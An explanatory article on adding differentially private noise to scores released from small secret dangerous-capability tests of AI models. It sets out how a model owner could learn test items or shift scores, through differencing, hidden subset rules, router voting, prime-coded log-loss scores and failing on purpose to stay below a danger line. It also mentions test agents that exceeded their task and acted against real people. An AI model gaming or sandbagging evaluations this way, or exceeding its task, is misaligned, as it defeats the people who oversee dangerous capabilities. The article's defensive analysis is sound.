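# Differentially private release of scores from small dangerous-capability tests

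## Background: secret tests, sealed evaluations and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private score release reports how an AI model did on a secret test while limiting what readers can learn about the questions from the score. The tester adds random noise to the score, calculating the amount so that swapping any one question for another changes the probability of any given result by no more than a chosen factor. Computer scientists developed the underlying method, differential privacy, in the 2000s for statistics about people, such as census tables. Nobody appears to have used it yet on a published score from a dangerous-capability test. The case for doing so rests on established theory and on indirect evidence from machine-learning leaderboards, private benchmarks and a few pilot evaluations in sealed hardware.

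### Why both sides keep secrets

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs such tests, and they can be realistic. For one cyber evaluation, the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after this incident and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

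A test consists of items, which are questions or tasks, and each item gets a score between 0 and 1. The test owner is the evaluator or state that wrote the items and wants to keep them secret. The model owner is the company or state whose model is being tested.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) sets out test owners' two main reasons for secrecy. One is contamination. If test items end up in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Contamination is common and often accidental. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Researchers cause some of the leakage themselves when they test models through commercial interfaces. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues,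 2024) reports a survey by Balloccu and colleagues in which 42% of the reviewed papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked samples from 263 benchmarks.

The other reason for keeping tests secret is that an item about cyberattacks or pathogens may contain hazardous information, so a leak could do harm even if no model trained on it. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators may want to hide their scoring methods. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that recognised the official test from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel.

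The model owner's chief secret is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and developers and governments also treat theft of the weights as a security matter because a thief could misuse the model. So most outside evaluators never get a copy. They send their test items to the model through an interface that the owner runs, which protects the weights but lets the owner see the items. The owner may promise not to log anything, but the evaluator has no good way to check. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of items and withheld the fully private set.

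Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting deadlock the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. The model owner M and the evaluator E each have a private set, P_M and P_E, of information they want to keep from the other, and a required set, R_M and R_E, of information they need from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The score is hard to classify in this scheme because the evaluation exists to produce it, but it is computed from both the secret items and the secret weights. A model owner who receives the score therefore receives something computed from the evaluator's private set.

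### The double-blind pilot

Several groups have tried to break the deadlock with an enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can check. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that exists only while the enclave runs. It also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the enclave's software, using a private key derived from secrets burned in at the factory. Before sending in any data, each party checks that the signed hash matches the one it expects, a procedure called attestation.

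*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial across two organisations, which had little at stake. The trial used GPT-2, a public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential ones. With everyone on a single call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation and file transfer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

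A test with real secrets followed two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model from Google DeepMind, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and their subjects ranged from chemical, biological and nuclear hazards to hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

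OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software, called PySyft. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out in 2026 runs as follows:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its items and its evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, and gets no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
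4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can give the other a mock model or a mock test to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out lines that it considers proprietary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A tool certifies that the blacked-out lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
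7. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to one party or to both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It is less clear what information left the enclave and who received it. In Trask and colleagues' overview diagram, the enclave sends aggregate metrics to the evaluator. In their account of the AVERI run, however, the evaluator's staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them, which suggests that the scoring took place outside the enclave. They publish no scores and no number of prompts, and they do not state whether Google received a result. This matters because Google could learn about the prompts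 from a score only if it received one. But a model owner who has to act on a result, or answer for it to a regulator, will normally learn it.

Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code was not inspected, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. The general case for enclaves depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider and the model owner belonged to the same company, which made the pilot more dependent than usual on that assumption.

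The pilot also wasn't quite a dangerous-capability test, because its prompts mostly tested whether the model would produce harmful content, rather than the most it could do. Isaac and colleagues say the method would be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The US government has shown interest too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement covers evaluations in which models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security.

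### The score still gets out

A year before the pilot, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that, unlike the pilot, publishes the result. An auditor loads test code and data into an enclave, and the model's provider loads the model. The audit code then outputs a single aggregate result, R. The enclave posts R to a public log with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the audit. Someone who uses the model later can check that it is the same model that produced R.

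The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The run cost 21.7 times as much as inference on a GPU, largely because the enclaves ran on ordinary processors. The trial showed that the system worked, but it put no real secret at risk because both the model and the benchmarks were public.

Neither system adds noise to what it releases. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues publishes R exactly as the audit code computes it. For example, they report that the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts in one benchmark, which with 500 prompts means exactly 12 answers. Trask and colleagues describe no noise, and OpenMined mentions differential privacy only in a list of privacy technologies.

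A gap remains that better hardware will not close, because an enclave hides the computation but the parties disclose its output on purpose. Rajore and colleagues built a platform for private benchmarks whose strongest option replaces the enclave with pure cryptography. Even that option guarantees only that nobody learns anything "other than the results of the computation", and the platform then posts those results on a public leaderboard. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes an architecture by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain with controls that restrict and monitor the data leaving the enclave. Such controls could catch a stray prompt, but they would let an agreed score through because the evaluation is meant to release it.

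The textbook puzzle that Trask and colleagues use to explain secure computation has the same gap. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They send the balances to an enclave, which outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Neither sees the other's balance, but a millionaire with $5 million who learns that the other is richer knows that the other has more than $5 million. If she could repeat the comparison with invented balances, she would soon have the figure. A model owner who submits several models to one secret test is in a similar position, because every exact score gives the owner more information about the same test items.

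### The guarantee, stated exactly

Suppose a test has 40 items, ten in each of four topics, and a model either solves an item (1) or fails it (0). The two sides have agreed on a danger line of 20 correct, and the model's true score is 17. The model owner plans five submissions, each consisting of one run of a model on the test and the release of a result. If the owner somehow already knew how its model did on 39 of the items, an exact count of 17 would reveal whether the model had solved the fortieth.

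Differential privacy limits how much a released result can settle. Call two tests neighbours if they have the same number of items, n, and replacing a single item turns one into the other. The number n is public, and nothing in the method hides that this test has 40 items. Let M be the whole procedure that runs a fixed model on a test, computes the score and adds the noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring tests D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

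Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter, which the parties fix in advance. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. The condition applies to each pair of neighbours in both orders, so replacing one item can raise or lower the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε.

An exact score fails this condition however large epsilon is. Replacing an item that the model solves with one that it fails lowers the count from 17 to 16. The probability of releasing "17" then falls from 1 to 0, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. Randomness in a language model's answers does not solve this problem. A model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, but it will always solve some items and never solve others, and swapping one kind for the other still shifts the score for certain. The release therefore needs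 deliberately added noise, wide enough to blur a change of one item.

Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on how confident the model owner can become about a secret item. Suppose the model owner has narrowed item 23 down to two versions, A and B, which it thinks equally likely, and in the worst case knows the other 39 items word for word. By Bayes' rule, its odds after seeing the released score are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of that score under the two versions. The definition of differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, so from even odds, the model owner's confidence in either version can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table gives this ceiling for four values of epsilon, and also the ceiling for a model owner who starts out thinking version A only 10% likely.

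| Epsilon | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest confidence from a 50% start | Highest confidence from a 10% start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the score is nearly useless to the gambler. At 5, the inequality still holds but allows near-certainty, so calling a release "differentially private" tells readers little unless epsilon is also given. These figures are upper limits, and a typical result may shift the odds less. They hold regardless of the model owner's prior knowledge or computing power. But they limit only what can be learned about single items, so the score can still support the overall conclusion both sides want from the test, such as that the model is probably still below the danger line.

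No later processing of a released result can weaken the guarantee, provided that nobody goes back to the test items. If someone applies a function f to the noisy score, the event that f's output lands in some set T is the same as the event that the noisy score lands in the set of values that f sends to T, and the inequality already covers every set of values. (If f involves randomness, the same argument applies to each way the randomness could fall.) The model owner can therefore use the score in any analysis, now or in ten years, alongside any other information, and the factor that this one release contributes stays at or below e^ε. For the same reason, the test owner can simplify the output without weakening the guarantee, for example by rounding a noisy count of 17.4 to 17 or reporting only whether it falls below 20.

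Each further submission, however, draws new information from the items. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up. Five submissions at an epsilon of 1 each total 5, which raises the maximum chance of winning the bet about item 23 from 73% to 99.3%.

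## Working out what a model owner could learn from exact scores

A model owner could misuse exact scores in two ways. The first is to work out what the test items are about. This matters when the subjects are sensitive, because a list of the pathogens or software flaws a government tests for shows what it is worried about and perhaps what it knows. The second is to change the score without a matching change in capability. The owner would want an inflated score on a commercial benchmark, but may want a lower one on a dangerous-capability test to stay below the danger threshold. An owner who knew the tested subjects could remove only the model's knowledge of those subjects and keep every related dangerous skill. The owner could also get a low score without knowing the subjects, by making the model fail on purpose.

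Either harm can occur without the other. Some attacks raise a score without the owner learning any test item, and a simple comparison can reveal a subject the test covers without raising any score.

### Comparing two submissions

Suppose the owner has a smaller model that scores 14 of 40. The owner removes one subject, say coronaviruses, from a copy of the model, either by retraining it without the relevant documents or by having it refuse every question about the subject. The copy scores 11. Because the two submissions are otherwise identical, the owner can subtract one score from the other and infer that about three items on the secret test depend on knowledge of coronaviruses. The owner could not learn this from either score alone.

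Database researchers call this differencing. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a loans database that answers only questions about totals. An attacker counts the loans with a certain status among clients 2000 to 3000, then counts again without client 2744. The difference between the two totals reveals that client's loan status.

The figure of three is approximate. The difference misses any items on the subject that the full model also failed. Retraining may also have damaged neighbouring knowledge, in which case fewer than three of the items are about coronaviruses (the refusing copy avoids this problem). Models also answer with some randomness. If ten of the items were coin flips for this model, the difference between its scores on two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 items, and a drop of three would be weak evidence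 of a real change. However, the owner controls the model and can often make its answers repeatable.

A developer can make the comparison without any bad intent. For example, a developer that filters virology out of its training data to make a model safer will want to test the model with and without the filter, and will then have both scores.

With five submissions, a model owner could submit the complete model once and use each of the other four to check the effect of dropping one subject. If the test owner also released a score for each of the four topics, each of those four submissions could drop one subject from every topic, and the topic scores would show the four effects separately. The model owner could then check 16 subjects instead of four.

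The number of possible results sets an upper limit on what the owner can learn. A total out of 40 has 41 possible values, or about 5.4 bits of information, so five totals carry at most 27 bits. Recording which of the 40 items a model solves takes 40 bits, so five totals are not enough to determine the full pattern in general. Four topic scores out of ten have 14,641 possible combinations, or 13.8 bits, so five sets could carry up to 69 bits. The true amounts are lower because scores tend to cluster around the middle. Even so, the limit does little to protect the test's content, because whether the test covers coronaviruses at all is a single bit.

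### Asking about many subsets

A small error in the scores would spoil any one subtraction of this kind, but an attacker who asks enough questions can still recover nearly everything from answers that are all slightly wrong. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020), by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, sets out the proof, which applies to a secret test as follows.

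Suppose the owner has collected 40 candidate items from older tests and published papers, and wants to know which of them the secret test uses. Call the length of this list n. (Here it happens to equal the length of the test.) The owner teaches a model the answers to all the candidates, then has it answer only those in a chosen subset and refuse everything else. The score is the number of candidates in that subset that appear on the test. Suppose that each released score may be wrong by up to E items. The simplest version of the attack has three steps:

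1. The owner asks about every possible subset of the list.
2. It searches for a guess, meaning a marking of each candidate as "on the test" or "not on the test", that agrees with every released score to within E. At least one such guess exists, because the truth is one.
3. It accepts the first guess that passes. That guess is wrong about at most 4E candidates.

To see why, suppose a guess were wrong about more than 4E candidates. More than 2E of those mistakes would have to go in the same direction. Say the test uses these candidates and the guess leaves them out. The owner asked about exactly that group at some point, without knowing that it mattered. The true count for the group is above 2E, while the guess implies a count of zero. No released score can lie within E of both, so the search would have rejected the guess. With errors of up to 2 items (5 percentage points), the owner would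 correctly classify at least 32 of the 40 candidates.

Asking about every subset would take about 1.1 trillion submissions, so this version is only a proof of concept. The practical version asks about random subsets, and the number of subsets it needs grows only in proportion to n. The owner uses linear programming (a standard, fast optimisation method) to find a value between 0 and 1 for each candidate that fits all the scores, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. With high probability, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times E². If E is well below the square root of n, the mistakes are a small share of the list.

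For n = 40, the square root is about 6 items, or 16 percentage points. This is best read as a scale, because the theorem is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows and leaves the constant open, so it does not guarantee any particular number of correct guesses for a list of 40. Giving a few wildly wrong answers would not protect the test owner, because the fast attack still works if only three-quarters of the answers are accurate.

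A useful score has to distinguish a model at 17 from one at the danger line of 20. That requires an error below 3 items, which is well within the range where reconstruction works. The test owner is protected here because there are only five submissions, and the attack needs something on the order of 40 or more. Larger errors don't guarantee privacy. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a system could answer every question from a random half of the records. That would prevent reconstruction of the full list but could still expose everything about the half it used.

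A model owner can pose subset questions because the enclave runs its model on the real items. The model receives each prompt, so it can follow a rule about which ones to answer. Fine-tuning could hide such a rule in the weights, which the test owner never sees. The harder requirement is that the model owner must already know which candidates the rule selects, or it will get a count without knowing what was counted. Without a candidate list, it can't run this attack on individual items, but it could run a version on subjects to learn how many items cover each one.

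The rule need not list its members. Diffix, a commercial database system from the start-up Aircloak, added noise for every condition in a question, so an attacker who spelled out a random subset client by client would have got an answer too noisy to use. Aloni Cohen and Nissim avoided this with a single arithmetic condition. It raised a multiple of the client number to a fractional power and kept the client if a certain digit of the result was below 5, which selected about half the clients more or less at random. In *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, Cohen and colleagues report that the attack got the loan status right for all 455 clients it targeted. A model could apply the same kind of rule to the text of a prompt. However, the Diffix attackers knew the client numbers beforehand, and a model owner may not have a comparable list.

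### Raising a score without reading the test

The best experimental evidence on exact scores comes from machine-learning leaderboards and concerns the second harm. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the scoring system of Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions. Competitors receive the test inputs and submit a label for each, while Kaggle keeps the correct labels secret. If the labels are 0 or 1, an attacker only has to submit many random lists of labels, keep those that score at least 50%, and build a final list by majority vote among them.

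A random list that scores above 50% agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance. In the vote, the random parts of the lists tend to cancel out and the slight agreement adds up. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n labels, the final list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), with probability two-thirds. The proof allows each score to be wrong by up to 1/√n, which for 40 items is again 16 percentage points. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was too precise to prevent this. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score, the final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

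Random guessing fails on an item that asks for a working exploit. Allouah and Duchi, in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), avoid this problem by guessing which model should answer. They take two existing language models that make different mistakes and submit thousands of routers, which are random rules for sending each prompt to one model or the other. The final router sends each prompt to the model chosen by most of the routers that scored well.

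They tried this on four language-model benchmarks, splitting the items into a reused set, which produced the scores, and a held-out set, which they used only at the end. They compared two kinds of feedback. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. With aggregate feedback, the attacker saw a single overall score, and only when it set a new record. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. The rates below come from 250 trials per benchmark.

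| Benchmark | Reused items | Submissions | False winners, task-level feedback | False winners, one aggregate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial, so all of these wins were spurious. LiveBench had by far the fewest items and the highest false-winner rate with one aggregate score, despite getting a sixteenth of the submissions. Smaller benchmarks would be expected to produce more false winners, but four benchmarks are too few to attribute the result to size. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set a record, so the aggregate attacker had almost nothing to learn from. Both kinds of feedback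 also left out some results, so an owner who received every exact score would have more information than the aggregate attacker did.

A model owner can use this method without seeing the prompts. The researchers fixed every routing rule before looking at the reused items, and a rule can ignore a prompt's meaning entirely, for example by scrambling its text into heads or tails. In an enclave, the router would apply each rule to the hidden prompts, and the owner would get back only the scores. The owner would then discard the rules that did badly and combine the rest into a final model, which would take a new vote on each prompt inside the enclave. Sealed hardware does not prevent this. The owner does need two models with complementary strengths. Allouah and Duchi picked theirs using a separate set of items from the same benchmark, but a model owner would have to use similar public items.

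This example works out what routing could achieve on the 40-item test with five submissions rather than two thousand. Suppose the owner has two models that each solve 17 items, 12 of which both solve and 5 of which the other fails. A router between them always gets the 12 shared items, and the rest of its score depends on how many of the 10 items that only one model solves it sends to the right model. The owner submits the two models and two random routers, then picks the router whose score was further from 17. If that score was below 17, the owner reverses the router's choices between the models. The resulting router is the fifth submission, and its expected score is 18.8. Five exact scores therefore gain the owner a little under two items, through luck that would not carry over to a fresh test. The same method could be used to lower a score. Two models that each solve 21 items would yield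 a router with an expected score of 19.2, just under the danger line, although failing on purpose would be easier.

### When one score is enough

The analysis so far assumes that the score counts solved items. Some tests instead ask the model for probabilities and score them by log-loss, the average over all items of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* that a single exact log-loss score can reveal every correct answer on a yes/no test of any length.

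*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler construction and an example with five questions. The attacker sets the odds of "yes" at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to 1, using a different prime for each question, which gives probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the score is one-fifth of the natural logarithm of 2304/55, or about 0.747, the attacker multiplies it by −5, takes the exponential, and multiplies by the product of the five denominators, 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. The result is 165. Its only prime factorisation is 3 × 5 × 11, so the answers to the second, third and fifth questions are "yes" and the other two are "no".

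A single score needs at least 13 significant digits to identify the answer key to forty yes/no questions, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Computers commonly store numbers to about 15 digits, so a test owner who released the stored value in full might reveal the whole key. A score rounded to three digits has at most 1,000 possible values, enough to determine nine answers. Rounding protects the key less if the test owner also releases a second metric. If that metric is the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks the "yes" questions above the "no" questions, the minimum falls to seven digits of each.

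Adding a fixed amount of noise to log-loss scores does not protect the labels. Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that an attacker who knows a bound on the error, however large, can still recover every label with one query, given unlimited precision and computing time. Log-loss has no upper limit, so the attacker can choose probabilities extreme enough to put the possible scores further apart than the noise can blur. A count of solved items does not allow this, because no item can change it by more than 1, which is a good reason to keep every item's score between 0 and 1.

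On a secret test, the owner would not know the order of the questions. Its model could instead compute a prime from the text of each prompt. The owner would then learn that the prompt matching a certain code has the answer "yes", which reveals little about the prompt's content. But the owner's next model could store the list of codes and answers and get a perfect score on questions the owner had never read.

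### Why ordinary leaderboards have held up

Although these attacks are possible, the scores on most real leaderboards are fairly reliable. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle publishes scores on one part of each test during the competition and reveals scores on the other, private part only at the end. If competitors had adapted to the public part, their scores would have been lower on the private part. They found little sign of this, and even among the top submissions any effect was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy.

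The exceptions usually had an identifiable cause, such as a non-random split or a very small test. One had only 90 public items. A competition with 50 public items and 1,770 submissions is not on the researchers' list of exceptions, but this is weak reassurance because, with so few items, chance alone can shift a score by several points, enough to hide a fair amount of adaptation.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the record is good because most competitors use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best, which tells them very little else. Their Ladder mechanism enforces this limit by releasing only clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several tasks, because there are then many ways to be the best. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

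The good behaviour seen on Kaggle probably would not carry over to a motivated model owner with five submissions and a 40-item test. On Kaggle the private part decides the final ranking, so a competitor gains nothing by fitting the public part too closely. A model owner facing a dangerous-capability test may have no second test to pass. The test's small size does not help either, because each item is worth 2.5 points and a little luck can change the score a lot. The small number of submissions does help, and the routing example suggests that it helps a lot. An owner with five exact scores could shift its result by a couple of items, while one with thousands of attempts could probably shift it much further.

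The Kaggle record is nearly irrelevant to the other harm, because Kaggle gives every competitor the test inputs and hides only the labels. A study of its leaderboards therefore can't measure what people learn about secret questions from their scores. Nobody appears to have measured this for a small secret test. The coronavirus comparison took two submissions and one subtraction, so even a strict limit of five submissions would have let the owner check three more subjects.

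## Deciding what the noise must protect

Before anyone can calculate how much noise to add, the test owner has to decide what the noise should hide, and from whom. Noise that hides each individual item may still let the model owner discover that three of the items concern coronaviruses. On a 40-item test, some of the test owner's options require so much noise that the score becomes useless.

### One item, one source or one topic

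Differential privacy compares two tests that differ in a single item, but a test owner may need to protect more than one item. Suppose an evaluator wrote three items from the same unpublished report of a software flaw. Anyone who worked out one of them would learn about the flaw, so the noise has to hide all three together. Sometimes the noise has to hide a whole topic, for example when the evaluator does not want to reveal that it tests for virology at all.

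The guarantee for one item extends to several, but it weakens with each one. Call the real test D₀, and let Dₘ be the same test with m items replaced. Replacing the items one at a time leads from D₀ to Dₘ through a chain of neighbours, and each step changes the probability of any set of results S by a factor of at most e^ε:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(mε) × Pr[M(Dₘ) ∈ S].

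Under a property called group privacy, a guarantee of epsilon for one item becomes m times epsilon for a group of m items. An item-level epsilon of 1 therefore becomes 10 for a ten-item topic, which allows the model owner's odds to shift by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

To protect the topic at an epsilon of 1, the test owner has to set the item-level epsilon to 0.1. The Laplace mechanism, the standard way of adding noise to a count, has a scale of 1/ε items, which is also the average size of the error. At 0.1, the score on a 40-item test would therefore be off by 10 items on average.

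| What the noise should hide | Items | Largest factor if item-level epsilon is 1 | Highest confidence from a 50% start | Item-level epsilon that protects the group at 1 | Average error, in items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One item | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| Items from one source | 3 | 20 | 95% | 0.33 | 3 |
| One topic | 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.1 | 10 |
| The whole test | 40 | 2.4 × 10^17 | almost 100% | 0.025 | 40 |

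These are worst cases. When the score is a count of solved items, the leak depends on how much the score changes, which may be much less than the number of items replaced. If an ordinary model would solve six of ten virology items and five of ten chemistry items, replacing all ten virology items with the chemistry items changes its score by only one.

However, a model owner can deliberately cause the worst case by submitting a model that answers only virology questions. If the model solves every one, its true score is 10 when the test has a virology topic and 0 when it does not. Suppose the owner thinks the two equally likely and guesses "virology" whenever the released score is above 5. That guess is right 99.7% of the time with an average error of 1 item, and 70% of the time with an average error of 10. A test owner might notice a model that refuses three-quarters of the questions, but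 the method works just as well if the model gives wrong answers instead.

Noise large enough to hide a ten-item topic would make this test's released score too unreliable to use. A model that actually solves 17 items would receive a released score of 20 or above about 37% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the noise protects single items. A 400-item test could hide a ten-item topic with much less loss of accuracy, because an average error of 10 items would be only 2.5 percentage points.

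The owner of a 40-item test can reduce the noise it needs in two ways. It can announce the four topics and protect only the items within them. Or it can limit each sensitive subject to one or two items, though the test would then provide little information about any one subject. Announcing the topics is probably better when they are easy to guess.

### Why a test differs from a census

Differential privacy was developed for surveys, where there were good reasons to protect single records and leave facts about groups alone. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. An insurer reads it and raises premiums for smokers, including Alice. This happens whether or not Alice took part, so removing her record would not have helped her. Its version of the guarantee therefore compares what an attacker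 concludes from the real data with what the attacker would have concluded if one person's record had been replaced.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 count, and some of its staff make the same distinction. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) count an unwanted inference about a person as a breach only if including that person's data caused it. They cite a cancer study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972. Its findings reveal something about the health of a chain smoker born in the 1980s, but they cannot breach that person's privacy because the study did not include their data. On this view, a good method limits what including a person's data reveals about them and preserves the general findings.

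This rule suits data about people because each person has a claim only over their own record, whereas a test owner has a claim over all 40 items. A quarter of those items concern virology. Under the census standard, that proportion is a general finding that the noise should preserve, but it may be the most valuable secret in the test.

A test owner has different choices from a survey participant, who can withhold only their own record. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that the usual guarantee suits a single person deciding whether to take part, whereas what an attacker can infer overall matters to the participants collectively. A test owner is in the position of all the participants together, because it can withhold every item by refusing to run the test.

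### The dispute over correlated items

Items on the same topic are correlated, so learning the subject of one tells the model owner something about the others. This affects even the protection of single items. The 73% ceiling on the bet about item 23 holds if the owner already knows the other 39 items or believes that the items are unrelated. An owner who doesn't know the other items but believes they are correlated can sometimes learn more about item 23. For example, the owner might believe that item 23 belongs to a block of ten items that are either all about viruses or all about bacteria. If it submits the virology-only model, the score gives evidence about the whole block, and at an item-level epsilon of 1 the owner could become 99.995% sure that item 23 is about viruses.

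Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). In one of their examples, which Tschantz and colleagues retell, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob and all his links would leave that friendship in the data as evidence that he was there. Secret tests could have the same problem if an evaluator based one item on an intelligence report and colleagues then wrote similar items. Replacing the original item would leave the similar ones as evidence of the report.

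Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a more general definition. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, ask whoever holds the data to specify the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the beliefs that attackers might plausibly hold. For every pair of secrets s and t, every such belief θ and every possible result ω, the release must satisfy

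Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | t, θ],

and the same with s and t exchanged. The probability on each side now takes in everything that the attacker thinks goes along with the secret. If s is "item 23 is about viruses", the left side includes the chance that nine other items are about viruses too.

They prove that ordinary differential privacy meets this standard for individual records when attackers believe the records are independent. If attackers may believe the records are correlated, some differentially private methods let the odds shift by more than a factor of e^ε. Protecting against every conceivable belief would require the release to look nearly the same for any two possible tests, which would make the score worthless.

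Other researchers used this point to criticize differential privacy itself. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal writes that the method implicitly assumes independent records. With Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty, he used friendships on the social network Gowalla to infer users' locations from differentially private answers. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that it makes no such assumption. He argued that it hides the data that comes from a person and was never meant to hide everything about them. Liu confirmed in the same thread that the team's attacker gains something even at an epsilon of zero, when the released answers carry no information. Part of the leak the team measured must therefore come from what the attacker already knew.

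Tschantz and colleagues offer a way to settle this by separating the effect of changing a person's record from the effect of changing the attribute it describes. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Changing her genes would also change Byron's, and so alter both records, which raises the limit to a factor of e^(2ε). Neither limit depends on the records being independent.

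An evaluator's decision to cover virology is like Ada's genes, except that it determines ten records instead of two. Its limit is 10ε, the same as under group privacy. A test owner can therefore accept McSherry's account of what the guarantee means and still conclude that item-level protection is too weak for a shared theme.

According to *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), a release can reveal noticeably less than epsilon suggests when the attacker is very uncertain about the data. A model owner may well be that uncertain about an item's exact wording, but less so about its topic, since the plausible topics are probably few enough to list.

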